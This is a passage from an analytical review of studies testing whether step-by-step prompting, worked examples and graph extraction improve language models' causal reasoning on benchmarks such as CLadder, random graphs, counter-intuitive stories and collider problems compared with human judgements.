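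1. **Extract the causal graph.** The arrows run from vulnerability to vaccination, from vulnerability to death, and from vaccination to death.
2. **Choose the question type from a list of ten.** This one is an "average treatment effect".
3. **Write the question in symbols.** It becomes P(death | do(vaccination)) − P(death | do(no vaccination)).
4. **Collect the figures.** These are the four death rates in the table and the 50% share of vulnerable people.
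5. **Derive the formula.** The prompt suggests do-calculus, a set of rules for replacing expressions that contain "do" with ordinary probabilities. Here it leads to backdoor adjustment for vulnerability.
6. **Calculate.** 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.058) = −0.039, so vaccination lowers the death rate by 3.9 percentage points.

A second message then asks for a one-word answer, which is "No".

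This prompt contains much more than a request to think step by step. The second instruction lists exactly the ten types that the program can generate, the third introduces the "do" notation, and the sixth states that the question has an answer. The model still has to work out that it should hold vulnerability fixed, but the prompt supplies most of the method. Jin and colleagues compared CausalCoT only with the question alone. They didn't test a plain "think step by step" prompt, so their results can't separate the benefit of writing out steps from the benefit of being shown which steps to write.

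Yes-or-no scoring can also hide mistakes. A second illustration of the same question in the paper assigns the death rates to the wrong groups and gets −0.021. The answer is still "No", so a scorer would mark it correct.

### Where the gain came from

Jin and colleagues tested the prompt on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50%.

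| Questions | Question alone | CausalCoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.0 | 70.4 | 8.4 |
| Association | 63.0 | 83.4 | 20.3 |
| Intervention | 62.8 | 67.5 | 4.7 |
| Counterfactual | 60.6 | 62.1 | 1.5 |
| Sensible stories | 62.3 | 69.3 | 7.0 |
| Absurd stories | 60.5 | 70.1 | 9.7 |
| Invented words | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 |

About three quarters of the overall 8.4-point gain came from association questions, which need probability theory but not causal inference. On the other two levels combined, the prompt added about three points, and the 1.5-point gain on counterfactual questions could be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore much larger than the improvement in GPT-4's causal inference.

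The researchers emphasise the gain on absurd stories, but it is only 2.7 points larger than the gain on sensible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the prompt helped about equally with familiar and unfamiliar content. This is some evidence for assertion (b), that models with chain-of-thought prompting reason causally on unfamiliar material, though only for textbook causal graphs with renamed variables.

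Results on an earlier version of the dataset were less favourable. With GPT-4 as of May 2023, CausalCoT raised overall accuracy from 64.3% to 66.6% but lowered accuracy on counterfactual questions from 63.1% to 58.2%. Leaving out any one of the first four instructions reduced overall accuracy to between 63.4% and 64.5%, about the same as GPT-4 without the prompt.

Jin and colleagues also checked the individual steps in the newer version. GPT-4 scored 97 out of 100 for reading the graph, on a measure that penalises both missing and invented arrows, and its arithmetic was right 99% of the time. It scored only 51 on the same kind of measure for identifying the question type, and it derived the correct formula in 53 of a sample of 100 responses. Overall, 70% of its final answers were correct, so if that sample is typical, at least one answer in six was right despite a wrong formula. GPT-4's errors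 in 2023 were mostly in choosing a method, and naming do-calculus in the prompt often wasn't enough to make it use the method correctly.

A solved example also helped GPT-4 with some questions of other types. Examples about overall probabilities and about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it were generally the most useful. This transfer suggests that GPT-4 was doing more than copying a formula, although an example can also help by showing how to lay out the work.

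### The same prompt on a newer model

CausalCoT stopped helping after less than a year of model development. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) tested several prompts on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took 1,000 sensible CLadder questions, had GPT-4o write an absurd version and an invented-word version of each, and checked these versions by hand. They left out questions about which variables to adjust for, because those need no calculation.

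| Prompt | Sensible | Absurd | Invented words | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 85.3% | 83.7% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| CausalCoT | 81.1% | 80.2% | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Causal tree of thoughts | 87.5% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| Causal program of thoughts | 92.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |

CausalCoT made GPT-4o slightly worse at formal causal questions, and asking the model to think step by step made a difference small enough to be due to chance. The step-by-step prompt had about the same effect on questions with sensible stories as on those with invented words, so it gave no particular benefit on unfamiliar material.

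This doesn't show that written reasoning is useless, because the baseline prompt only asked the model to end with yes or no, so GPT-4o was free to reason first. The comparison mostly measures what an explicit request adds for a model that may already be writing steps. GPT-4o's baseline also differed by 20 points from the one that Jin and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The freedom to reason first, the newer model and the different sample of questions could each explain part of that difference. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it mainly to better models.

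They also sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers by cause. The model misunderstood the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27 and misread the figures in 8. It answered from intuition without calculating in only 23, and this is the mistake that asking for steps should fix. GPT-4o got 18% of the questions wrong, so fixing every mistake of this kind would have raised its accuracy by about four percentage points. The smaller GPT-4o mini answered from intuition in 40 of its 100 errors, so a weaker model had more to gain from being asked for steps.

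Sampling several CausalCoT responses and taking the majority answer brought the score back to about 82%, but ten responses worked no better than three. Voting helps when a model's errors are random, but not much when the model uses the same wrong method almost every time.

The two prompts that helped are the researchers' own, and both do more than ask for reasoning. In the causal tree of thoughts, the model writes three candidates for each of the difficult CausalCoT steps, scores them from 1 to 10 and continues with the best. In the causal program of thoughts, it writes code for DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, runs it and answers from the result. This second prompt also includes a code example for each of the three levels of the hierarchy and a warning about a common confusion in probability. It raised accuracy on sensible counterfactual questions from 70% to 93%, while asking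 for step-by-step reasoning raised it by only one percentage point. However, much of the method is in the software and the examples rather than in GPT-4o.

OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models from January 2025, scored 86.8% and 88.1% when given only the question. Their accuracy fell little or not at all when the questions used invented words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 65% on sensible stories to 54% on invented words. At least on these questions, whether models without guidance failed on unfamiliar content depended heavily on the model.

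### Random graphs with invented names

CLadder changes the variable names but keeps the textbook graphs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed both in *Do LLMs Have the Generalization Ability in Conducting Causal Inference?*, using random graphs of five to 15 variables with names such as "gpzfmaab". They wrote 4,188 questions about these graphs and tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

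There were four tasks. With letters in place of the invented names, one of the paper's example graphs has these arrows:

A → B; B → C, D and E; C → D and E; D → E

- **Path finding:** list every causal path from one variable to another. From B to D there are two, B → D and B → C → D.
- **Backdoor adjustment:** choose which variables to hold fixed when estimating an effect. For the effect of B on D the answer is none, because A affects D only through B. Holding C fixed would remove part of the effect.
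- **Factual inference:** work out from a set of rules whether an event happened. In the example, B happens if A does, C happens if B does, D happens if C does and B doesn't, and E happens if B doesn't or if C and D both do. If A happened, then B and C did too, but D and E did not.
- **Counterfactual inference:** work out what would have happened if some event had been different, for example whether E would have happened without C. It would not, because B would still have happened.

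Wang and colleagues compared seven prompts. One was the question alone, two added one or two examples with only the answers, and two added one or two worked chains, meaning examples with the reasoning written out. Another was the usual request to think step by step. The last was a short warning to check for likely mistakes, such as leaving out a path. These are the average scores for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Path finding | Backdoor adjustment | Factual inference | Counterfactual inference |
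|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 43% | 25% | 57% | 37% |
| One example, answer only | 53% | 25% | 74% | 56% |
| Two examples, answers only | 54% | 25% | 72% | 53% |
| Think step by step | 47% | 26% | 74% | 55% |
| One worked chain | 59% | 26% | 76% | 55% |
| Two worked chains | 60% | 26% | 67% | 57% |
| Warning about mistakes | 47% | 26% | 78% | 55% |

The baseline score in the first row is probably too low for a fair comparison. The percentages behind it correspond to whole numbers of answers only if the researchers used about 1,000 questions for each size of graph, compared with about 200 for the other prompts. The researchers named the variables in five ways, four of which added familiar words such as "virus", and models mostly did worse with those words. The baseline therefore seems to include harder questions, which would inflate every gain over it. Comparisons among the other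 six prompts don't have this problem.

### Method, format or reasoning

A worked chain can help by teaching a method, by showing what kind of answer the user wants, or by getting the model to reason before it answers. Comparing it with the other prompts helps separate these effects. An answer-only example shows the format without explaining the method, and a request to reason in steps provides neither a format nor a method.

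The prompting method seems to matter in path finding. GPT-4o scored six points higher with one worked chain than with one answer-only example, and 12 points higher than with a request for steps. But the advantage over answer-only examples was mostly smaller for the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at this task, scored 84% with one answer-only example and 86% with one worked chain. Llama did slightly better with two answer-only examples than with two worked chains.

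The benefit also shrank as the graphs grew. With two worked chains, GPT-4o found all the paths in 92.5% of the five-variable graphs but in only 24% of the 12-variable graphs. With the question alone, it scored 67% and 18%, so the gain fell from 25 points to six. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, which accepts only a complete and correct list. A model that finds each path with 90% reliability would list ten paths without a mistake only 35% of the time, even if it understood what a causal path was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70% on the largest graphs with one worked chain, so not all 2024 models declined as sharply.

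On factual inference, by contrast, GPT-4o scored between 74% and 78% with one worked chain, one answer-only example, a request for steps or a warning, and most of the differences among these prompts could be chance. The method in the worked chain therefore added little. A second chain lowered the score to 67%, and Llama did worse with one or two chains (75% and 69%) than with one or two answer-only examples (83% for both). The models may have followed the example's layout too closely when the new graph had a different structure, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

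The examples may also have cleared up an ambiguity. The statement "E happens if B doesn't" does not exclude other causes of E, so a careful reader might answer that the outcome can't be determined. In the answer key, an event with no listed cause does not happen, and one solved example is enough to show this. Any resulting gain would come from learning the rules of the test rather than from better causal inference. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o improved almost as much when told only to work in steps.

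The experiment also cannot completely isolate the effect of reasoning. Models could write out steps with any of the prompts, and the warning's instruction to check their reasoning may have had the same effect as asking for steps. The warning also worked much less well for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 48% with it and 61% with a request for steps.

The counterfactual scores are hard to interpret. On the smallest graphs, each question asks whether a single event would have happened, so random guessing should get half of them right. None of the five models reached 50% under any prompt, and GPT-4o's best score was 44%. Most models did better on larger graphs, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Scores below chance suggest that the answer key was based on a different interpretation of the questions than the models used, so the rise from 37% to about 55% may be weak evidence of better counterfactual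 reasoning.

Prompting seems to fail most clearly on backdoor adjustment, the most distinctively causal of the four tasks. Average accuracy stayed between 23% and 29% across all five models and all seven prompts. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a leading model of 2024 could not choose the right variables on an unfamiliar graph, even when given two complete demonstrations.

There is reason to doubt this result, however, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as much stronger models here but fell far behind them on the other tasks. Such uniform scores often point to a problem with the test. Many graphs have more than one correct adjustment set. If the arrows are X ← P ← Q → Y, holding either P or Q fixed blocks the path between X and Y. Exact-match scoring could therefore have marked valid alternatives as wrong. A better test would check whether the chosen variables block every backdoor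 path without opening any other, which might reveal differences between the prompts that exact matching hides.

### Putting causal links together

In path finding, the models had to list causal paths. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) tested whether models' answers about the strength of causes along a path are consistent with their answers about its parts. It used a word problem in which eight people receive sweets at a party. Each person is happy if they get enough sweets or if certain other people are happy, and every causal path from the first person, Xinyu, to the last, Yasmin, passes through Celine and then Daphne.

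The researchers measured each causal connection by the probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient. For Xinyu and Yasmin, this is the probability that Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were and unhappy if Xinyu were not. Since making someone happy never makes anyone else unhappy in this problem, the measure equals P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)). They proved that in graphs of this shape the measure for the whole route is the product of the measures for its parts:

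N(Xinyu → Yasmin) = N(Xinyu → Celine) × N(Celine → Daphne) × N(Daphne → Yasmin)

If the three parts had values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole route would have a value of 0.36, their product. A consistent model's answers about the parts should imply the same value for the whole route as its answers about the route itself.

The researchers calculated these values themselves from the models' answers to many yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the sweets. They produced 1,000 estimates of each value and counted an estimate as valid if it was within 10% of the true value. The chain-of-thought prompt added two worked examples, one factual and one counterfactual.

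Without the examples, at most 3% of GPT-4o's estimates were valid for any connection. With them, the average rose above 77% for connections shorter than the whole route, and above 95% when the researchers multiplied the parts together. But no estimate was valid under either prompt when the questions were directly about the whole route, between Xinyu and Yasmin. With the examples, GPT-4o's correct answers about the parts were enough to determine the answer it got wrong.

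In its written reasoning, the model sometimes left out one of the causes of a person's happiness, drew the wrong conclusion from the right causes, or stopped partway through the graph. The original questions included an instruction to be as concise as possible, which may have made the baseline unusually poor and encouraged the model to cut its reasoning short. Even so, the result resembles the decline in path finding on larger graphs. Worked examples made a large difference over short distances but none over the longest.

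OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got both the parts and the whole route right, and the worked examples made no significant difference on the whole route. Maasch and colleagues describe their experiment as a demonstration on one simple problem, so it can't establish how well o1 handles causal graphs in general. But o1's success shows that not all language models of the time failed as GPT-4o did.

### Comparisons published in 2026

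Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, compared prompts on the intervention questions in CLadder, both in their original wording and with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ in place of the variable names. The paper is recent, but the five models in this comparison date from 2024 and have only 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The average scores were:

| Prompt | Original words | Placeholders | No readable answer |
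|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.6% | 55.6% | 0% |
| CausalCoT | 30.9% | 25.8% | 48.1% |
| Shorter five-step prompt | 57.2% | 53.4% | 3.4% |

CausalCoT scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because the models gave no readable yes or no almost half the time, and the researchers counted those responses as wrong. Among the readable answers, roughly 55% were correct, compared with 59% for direct answers. The low score therefore reflects small models' difficulty in following a long prompt more than their causal reasoning. It still matters to anyone who uses the prompt, but it is not evidence that writing out steps destroys causal ability.

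The five-step prompt asks the model to list the arrows, write the intervention with "do" and finish in a fixed format. It lowered accuracy by two points on questions with placeholders and by more on questions with the original words. The difference between the two therefore shrank from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but this isn't evidence of better generalisation, which would require accuracy with placeholders to hold steady or rise.

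Yu and Zhou also tried prompts with five solved examples that contained no reasoning. These raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models, on questions with placeholders from 58% with direct answers to 72%. The examples all used ordinary words, so the model had to apply them to questions that looked different. The same examples made three of the four smaller models less accurate on the original wording. As with factual inference on random graphs, examples without written reasoning produced a large gain for at least one model.

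The placeholder questions have a flaw that could affect all these comparisons. The program sometimes replaced only part of a variable's name, producing questions like "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" A model might fail on that question because it is garbled, even if the model can reason about causes without familiar words.

Yu and Zhou tested newer and much larger models, including some from 2025 and 2026, but asked them only for direct answers, so those results can't show what a prompt would add. CLadder may also now be too easy to show this. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on newly generated CLadder questions, which leaves little room for any prompt to help. They suspect, however, that much of this success comes from shortcuts in how the program builds the questions.

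## Tests with stories and familiar subjects

Formal questions supply the causal links, so answering them requires no knowledge of the subject. Most causal questions people ask are about familiar things like prices, illnesses or jobs, and a model may be able to answer these from its training data without using any evidence it is given.

A prompt might list the altitude and temperature of several hundred weather stations and ask which affects the other. A statistician who knew the two columns only as X and Y would have to infer the direction from the numbers, which works only under extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the random noise. A model can instead answer from the column headings. If it adds a sentence about air pressure, its answer will look like a conclusion from the data. Swapping the two headings would test for this, because only an answer based on the numbers would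 change.

### High scores from names alone

The altitude pair comes from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables that researchers use to test statistical methods. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of the variables but not the measurements. GPT-4 correctly identified which variable was the cause 97% of the time, about 13 points better than the best earlier method. It scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if, say, a woman had touched a fire. When asked whether an event in a short story was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, it was right about 86% of the time.

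These results are the best early evidence that models can succeed without much guidance, but accuracy still depended on the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 80% on the Tübingen pairs, far above guessing, when the researchers asked a plain question about each direction separately. It scored about 90% when one question offered both directions as options, but that question also told the model to work step by step, so the gain could have come from the format, the steps or both.

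Kıcıman and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the collection. Given part of an entry, GPT-4 filled in about 60% of the missing fields and completed about a quarter of the entries without a mistake, so it had almost certainly trained on the collection. This makes the 97% useless as evidence about unfamiliar material, even though GPT-4 may not have answered by recalling the entries, since it could have learned about altitude and temperature from thousands of other texts. For the short stories, they ran a better check by writing 14 new ones set in a chemistry laboratory. GPT-4 judged necessary causes correctly in 13 and sufficient causes in 11. They also found that the models made simple mistakes that were hard to predict.

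Zečević and colleagues replied that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs does not imply causal inference, especially when the model never sees the data. They noted that even the collection's creators do not guarantee that all its answers are correct. They are right about inference from data, but calling such scores "meaningless" is too strong, because knowledge of likely causes is useful to anyone drawing a first causal graph. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo only variable labels. Questionnaire respondents rated its graphs the most accurate, slightly ahead of domain experts' graphs and far ahead of graphs that algorithms had learned from data.

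*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) reports a more damaging result from testing whether models could tell if one event in a text had caused another. On three datasets, GPT-4 was right about 92% to 97% of the causal pairs but only 34% to 41% of the non-causal ones. A model that wrongly labels many pairs as causal can still do very well on the Tübingen pairs, where the task is only to identify which variable is the cause.

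### Names against numbers

In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) ran a version of the heading-swap test on models from 2023, using nine datasets. Each prompt normally contained the variable names and a table of numbers, and the model had to list the causal links. The researchers then removed the numbers, replaced the names with nonsense words such as "bryoto", or rearranged the numbers to reverse the causal order in the data.

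The table gives some of GPT-4 Turbo's average F1 scores. F1 combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links the model finds, and 1 is perfect. The last column still counts the original links as correct, so a high score there means the model ignored the reversed data.

| Dataset | Names and numbers | Names only | Nonsense names, numbers | Names, reversed numbers |
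|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galton (family heights) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Alcohol | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Cement | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Stock | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

On these datasets GPT-4 Turbo clearly answered from the names. Removing the numbers hardly hurt it, and reversing them hardly changed its answers.

The low scores with nonsense names are harder to interpret, because working out a causal graph from a raw table takes a lot of calculation and the data often can't settle the direction of a link. When the researchers removed both the names and the numbers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.73 on Cement, far better than the 0.12 it scored with nonsense names and real numbers. Some of these scores must therefore reflect the model's habits when it guesses.

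Cai and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning with the nonsense names. This got the model to use the numbers, but its method was invalid. As they describe it, the model calculated correlations and inferred causal links directly from them, without testing whether a third variable could explain a correlation.

### Stories that contradict ordinary knowledge

A fairer test would give the model everything it needs in plain language, require no calculation, and make recall lead to the wrong answer. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this with short stories in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness seems to improve her thinking. The correct answer to whether the job led to increased happiness is therefore yes,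 indirectly. A model that relies on prior knowledge about stressful jobs will answer no.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, with further tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. To make about 2,500 stories, the researchers had a model invent events, linked them into chains, and had the model write a story from each chain. They then asked whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly. For a second set, they took chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. They chose 100 stories containing a causal relation that the model had separately classified as atypical, and 100 without one. Some versions used sentences written by GPT-4o, and others used the original web sentences.

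These are GPT-4o's scores on the CauseNet stories. "Conflict" means that the relation in question contradicts what the model had said is typical.

| Stories | Question alone | Step by step | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sentences, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o's sentences, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

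GPT-4o scored more than 30 points lower when questions conflicted with ordinary knowledge, and asking it to think step by step recovered about six of those points. The small Llama 3.1 8B did not clearly improve when asked to do the same. Its score fell from 61.4% to 57.9% on one set of conflicts and rose from 48.8% to 49.9% on the other.

Solved examples didn't fix the problem either. The researchers tried four of them with the invented stories, including one in which growing plants reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. That example shows how to answer when a story contradicts a textbook, but GPT-4o still mostly failed on such stories.

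The models also relied on the order in which a story mentioned events. In one story, an art exhibition inspires a wine tasting, which makes a charity fundraiser possible, but the text mentions the fundraiser first. GPT-4o did very well when the text put causes before effects and much worse when the order was reversed, particularly in long stories. Again, neither step-by-step reasoning nor solved examples helped much.

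### Why extracting the graph helped

For the last column of the table, the researchers gave the model the events in random order and asked it to arrange them into a single causal chain. A program then extracted the answer from the chain, so the model never answered the causal question itself. This raised the model's accuracy on the reversed stories by about 50%, matching its accuracy on stories told in the normal order.

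Yamin and colleagues then gave GPT-4o both the story and the chain it had extracted, with a note that each event in the chain was a cause of every later one. The model only had to check which of two events came first in the chain, but the improvement on the reversed stories disappeared. The researchers suggest that building the chain forces the model to consider the whole story, while seeing the story again leads it to return to its shortcut.

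This is good evidence that GPT-4o could read the causal relations in these stories but failed to use them. It also shows that "written steps" is too vague a description of guidance. Free reasoning, solved examples and a correct graph all put relevant text before the answer, but none of them worked reliably. A narrower task, in which ordinary knowledge about the two events had less chance to interfere, did work. CausalCoT, the six-step prompt from CLadder, also starts by extracting the graph, but it keeps the story in view for the remaining steps. A version adapted for stories like these should probably leave the story out of those steps.

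However, some of the rise from 67.2% to 98.7% may come from the instruction to make a single chain out of all the events, which implies that every event is connected to every other. GPT-4o's natural mistake on a conflicting story is to answer that the strange cause had no effect, and a single chain cannot represent that answer. This explanation fits the finding that extraction brought no clear improvement in stories with branching graphs, where several causes shared an effect or one cause had several effects.

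The human check has a similar gap. Graduate students reconstructed the exact chain in at least 97% of the stories they checked, but they too were given the events and asked to arrange them. The researchers don't report how people would answer the direct question, and some might well say no, particularly when the sentences come from unrelated web pages. For example, one chain in the data leads from streambank erosion to higher prices, and a reader could accept every link and still doubt that the erosion raised the prices.

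The study is evidence against assertion (b) about chain-of-thought prompting, at least for GPT-4o and similar models, which often gave wrong answers about unfamiliar causal relations even with the prompt. It also suggests that these models can handle such relations to some extent, because the same model could put the events in the right order when the researchers asked for that instead.

Newer models seem to need less help. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, closed the gap between normal and reversed stories, and the researchers report that models with more reasoning ability did significantly better on these failures. They take its occasional mistakes on the normal stories as a sign that it was reasoning rather than following a shortcut. That argument is weak, since a model can make mistakes for many reasons, but the closed gap is persuasive without it. *The Illusion of What If*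 (2026) still describes models as often reverting to real-world facts when a counterfactual premise conflicts with them, but it cites work from 2025, so this may not be true of the flagship models of late 2026.

### Caution that depends on the question

In these stories, models had a better answer available than the one they gave. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reports a similar result for a different skill, recognising when the evidence doesn't support a causal conclusion. For the paper, Hiroshi Okumura tested four models on six business situations in May 2026. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI tools, but the firm may have changed other things at the same time.

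Each situation had two prompts. The academic prompt described a statistical result and asked whether it showed that AI had caused the improvement. The practical prompt asked for advice, such as how to present a proposal to management. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the responses from 0 to 3. A response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as a confounder or reverse causation.

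In a separate run, Okumura followed each practical answer with one more request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

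The differences are very large. The last column strongly suggests that the models had the ability, because their answers brought up confounders and control groups even though the extra request mentioned neither. Okumura concludes that the models' tendency to be helpful suppresses their caution.

The prompts don't support that conclusion nearly as well, because five of the six practical ones leave out the data. In one, the user says only that the company would like to adopt AI agents and asks where to start. That prompt contains no correlation to be cautious about, so a response that doesn't discuss confounding may just be answering the question. The consulting case is the only practical prompt that includes the statistical result, and 34 of its 40 responses were cautious. The six that weren't all came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the other five prompts, only one of the 200 responses was cautious.

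The consulting prompt also asked "How should we judge this?", while the others asked for a plan or a pitch. Okumura thinks this explains the difference, and it might. To find out, someone would have to include the data and vary only whether the user asks for a judgment or a pitch. The request to reconsider has a similar problem because it names causal relationships, which the grader was looking for. A follow-up such as "please think again" would show whether the models needed more thought or just a prompt to discuss causation.

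The grading is a smaller worry, because Okumura blindly graded 50 responses and agreed with the automatic grade on 90% of them, although all 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's answers to practical prompts. The experiment also used only Japanese and covered only one topic, AI in business.

The study shows that models have an ability they don't always use, but it doesn't establish that a request for help is what stops them from using it. In either case, the practical advice for users is to ask explicitly whether the evidence supports a causal claim. This is also a form of guidance, but it tells the model what to focus on and doesn't ask for steps.

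### Familiarity and difficulty

Questions on unfamiliar material are usually harder in other ways too, so a drop in accuracy on them is not a reliable measure of how much a model had been relying on memory.

Srivastava and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2023 GPT-4 results, also tested a method that builds a graph from a language model's answers. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the Asia graph and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Memorisation probably explains part of this gap. But the five experts who worked on the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any link that at least two of them supported. One of those experts working alone might not have matched it well either. Without an individual expert's score for comparison, 0.54 could mean that the model had little to use beyond what it had memorised, or that it did about as well as a specialist on a question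 without a clear answer.

The stories have a similar problem. The links in the CauseNet chains come from sentences that people wrote, so most are plausible. The relations the model classified as atypical are probably more often between events several links apart, such as the erosion and the prices. If so, the conflicting questions required the model to follow longer chains of reasoning as well as set ordinary knowledge aside. The researchers could check this by comparing conflicting and ordinary pairs the same number of links apart, but they report only averages.

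Replacing familiar names with meaningless ones, as researchers have also done in collider problems, changes more than one thing too. Random strings are harder to keep track of than ordinary words, so a model can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to causation. A low score with nonsense names could mean that the model can't reason without facts memorised in training, or that it mixed up two strings. Familiar words don't always help, as the random-graph tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues showed.

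## Comparisons with human causal judgements

A model's low score on a causal question is easier to interpret when people have answered the same question. Dettki and colleagues (2025) used human answers that psychologists had collected years earlier for one small kind of problem.

### Two causes and one effect

In a 2017 experiment, Rehder and Waldmann taught 48 New York University students about a collider with two causes, using stories about weather, economics or sociology, which the students were unlikely to know much about. In one sociology version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students learned some facts about a society, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how likely another fact was.

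The stories don't say how common the causes are or how strongly they act, so no particular number is correct. The graph still restricts the pattern of answers. Suppose each cause produces high mobility 75% of the time, and unnamed factors produce it 20% of the time, all independently. With one cause present, the probability of high mobility is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.80. With both, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.95. If each combination of causes is equally common, 400 societies look like this:

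| Causes present | Societies | With high mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 20 |
| High urbanisation only | 100 | 80 |
| Low interest in religion only | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 100 | 95 |

Of the 275 societies with high mobility, 175 (64%) are highly urbanised. If we learn that one of these 275 societies has low interest in religion, the probability that it is highly urbanised falls to 54% (95 out of 175), because low interest in religion already helps to explain its high mobility. If we learn instead that its interest in religion is normal, the probability rises to 80% (80 out of 100). The gap between 80% and 54% measures how strongly one cause explains away the other.

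Urbanisation and interest in religion should be independent causes when mobility is unknown, because half of the societies in the table are highly urbanised whatever their interest in religion.

The students departed from both patterns. Their explaining-away gap was only about 10 points, and they rated one cause about 10 points more likely when the other was present, even with no information about the effect. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes weak explaining away as a common finding and notes that people who seem to break a closely related independence rule may have a fuller causal structure in mind. A student who suspected that a third factor drives both causes would be right to expect them to occur together.

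### Four early models

Dettki and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked them to reply with only a number. They also fitted a causal Bayesian network (a causal graph with probabilities attached) to each set of answers by finding the base rates and causal strengths that best reproduce the answers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the answers and the fitted network's predictions.

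| | Treats causes as independent | Other cause present: lowers estimate | Other cause absent: raises estimate | Correlation with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | Weakly | Weakly | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Weakly | Strongly | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Clearly | Barely | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | No | Strongly | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | No | Barely | 0.50 |

Three of the four models did better than the students on independence. But the students showed both halves of the explaining-away pattern, though only weakly, and no model fully showed both.

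The higher correlations are also weaker evidence for the language models than they look, because the researchers fitted a separate network to each student, and a single student's answers are likely to be noisy. Another analysis gives better evidence of a real difference. It used a psychological model in which people start by imagining that everything is present or everything is absent, then consider only a few alternatives. The psychological model improved the fit for people and GPT-3.5 but not for the other three language models, which suggests that those three don't share the human tendency to assume that things go together.

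These results count against assertion (a), that models do not reason causally without guidance, at least for this simple graph.

### Adding steps and removing familiar words

In their 2026 follow-up, Dettki and colleagues tested more than 20 models, with and without a request to think step by step. Dettki's (2025) master's thesis, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gives detailed results by model. The two works use the same benchmark and largely overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

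They use a network of the kind in the worked example, with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

Here b is the chance that the effect occurs without either cause, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and each C is 1 if its cause is present and 0 if not. The researchers fitted this network to ten of the eleven kinds of question and predicted the answers to the eleventh, repeating this for each kind. The table gives the resulting R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the network predicts no better than the average answer. "Placeholders" are random strings in place of the variable names.

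| Model | Ordinary words, direct | Ordinary words, steps | Placeholders, direct | Placeholders, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
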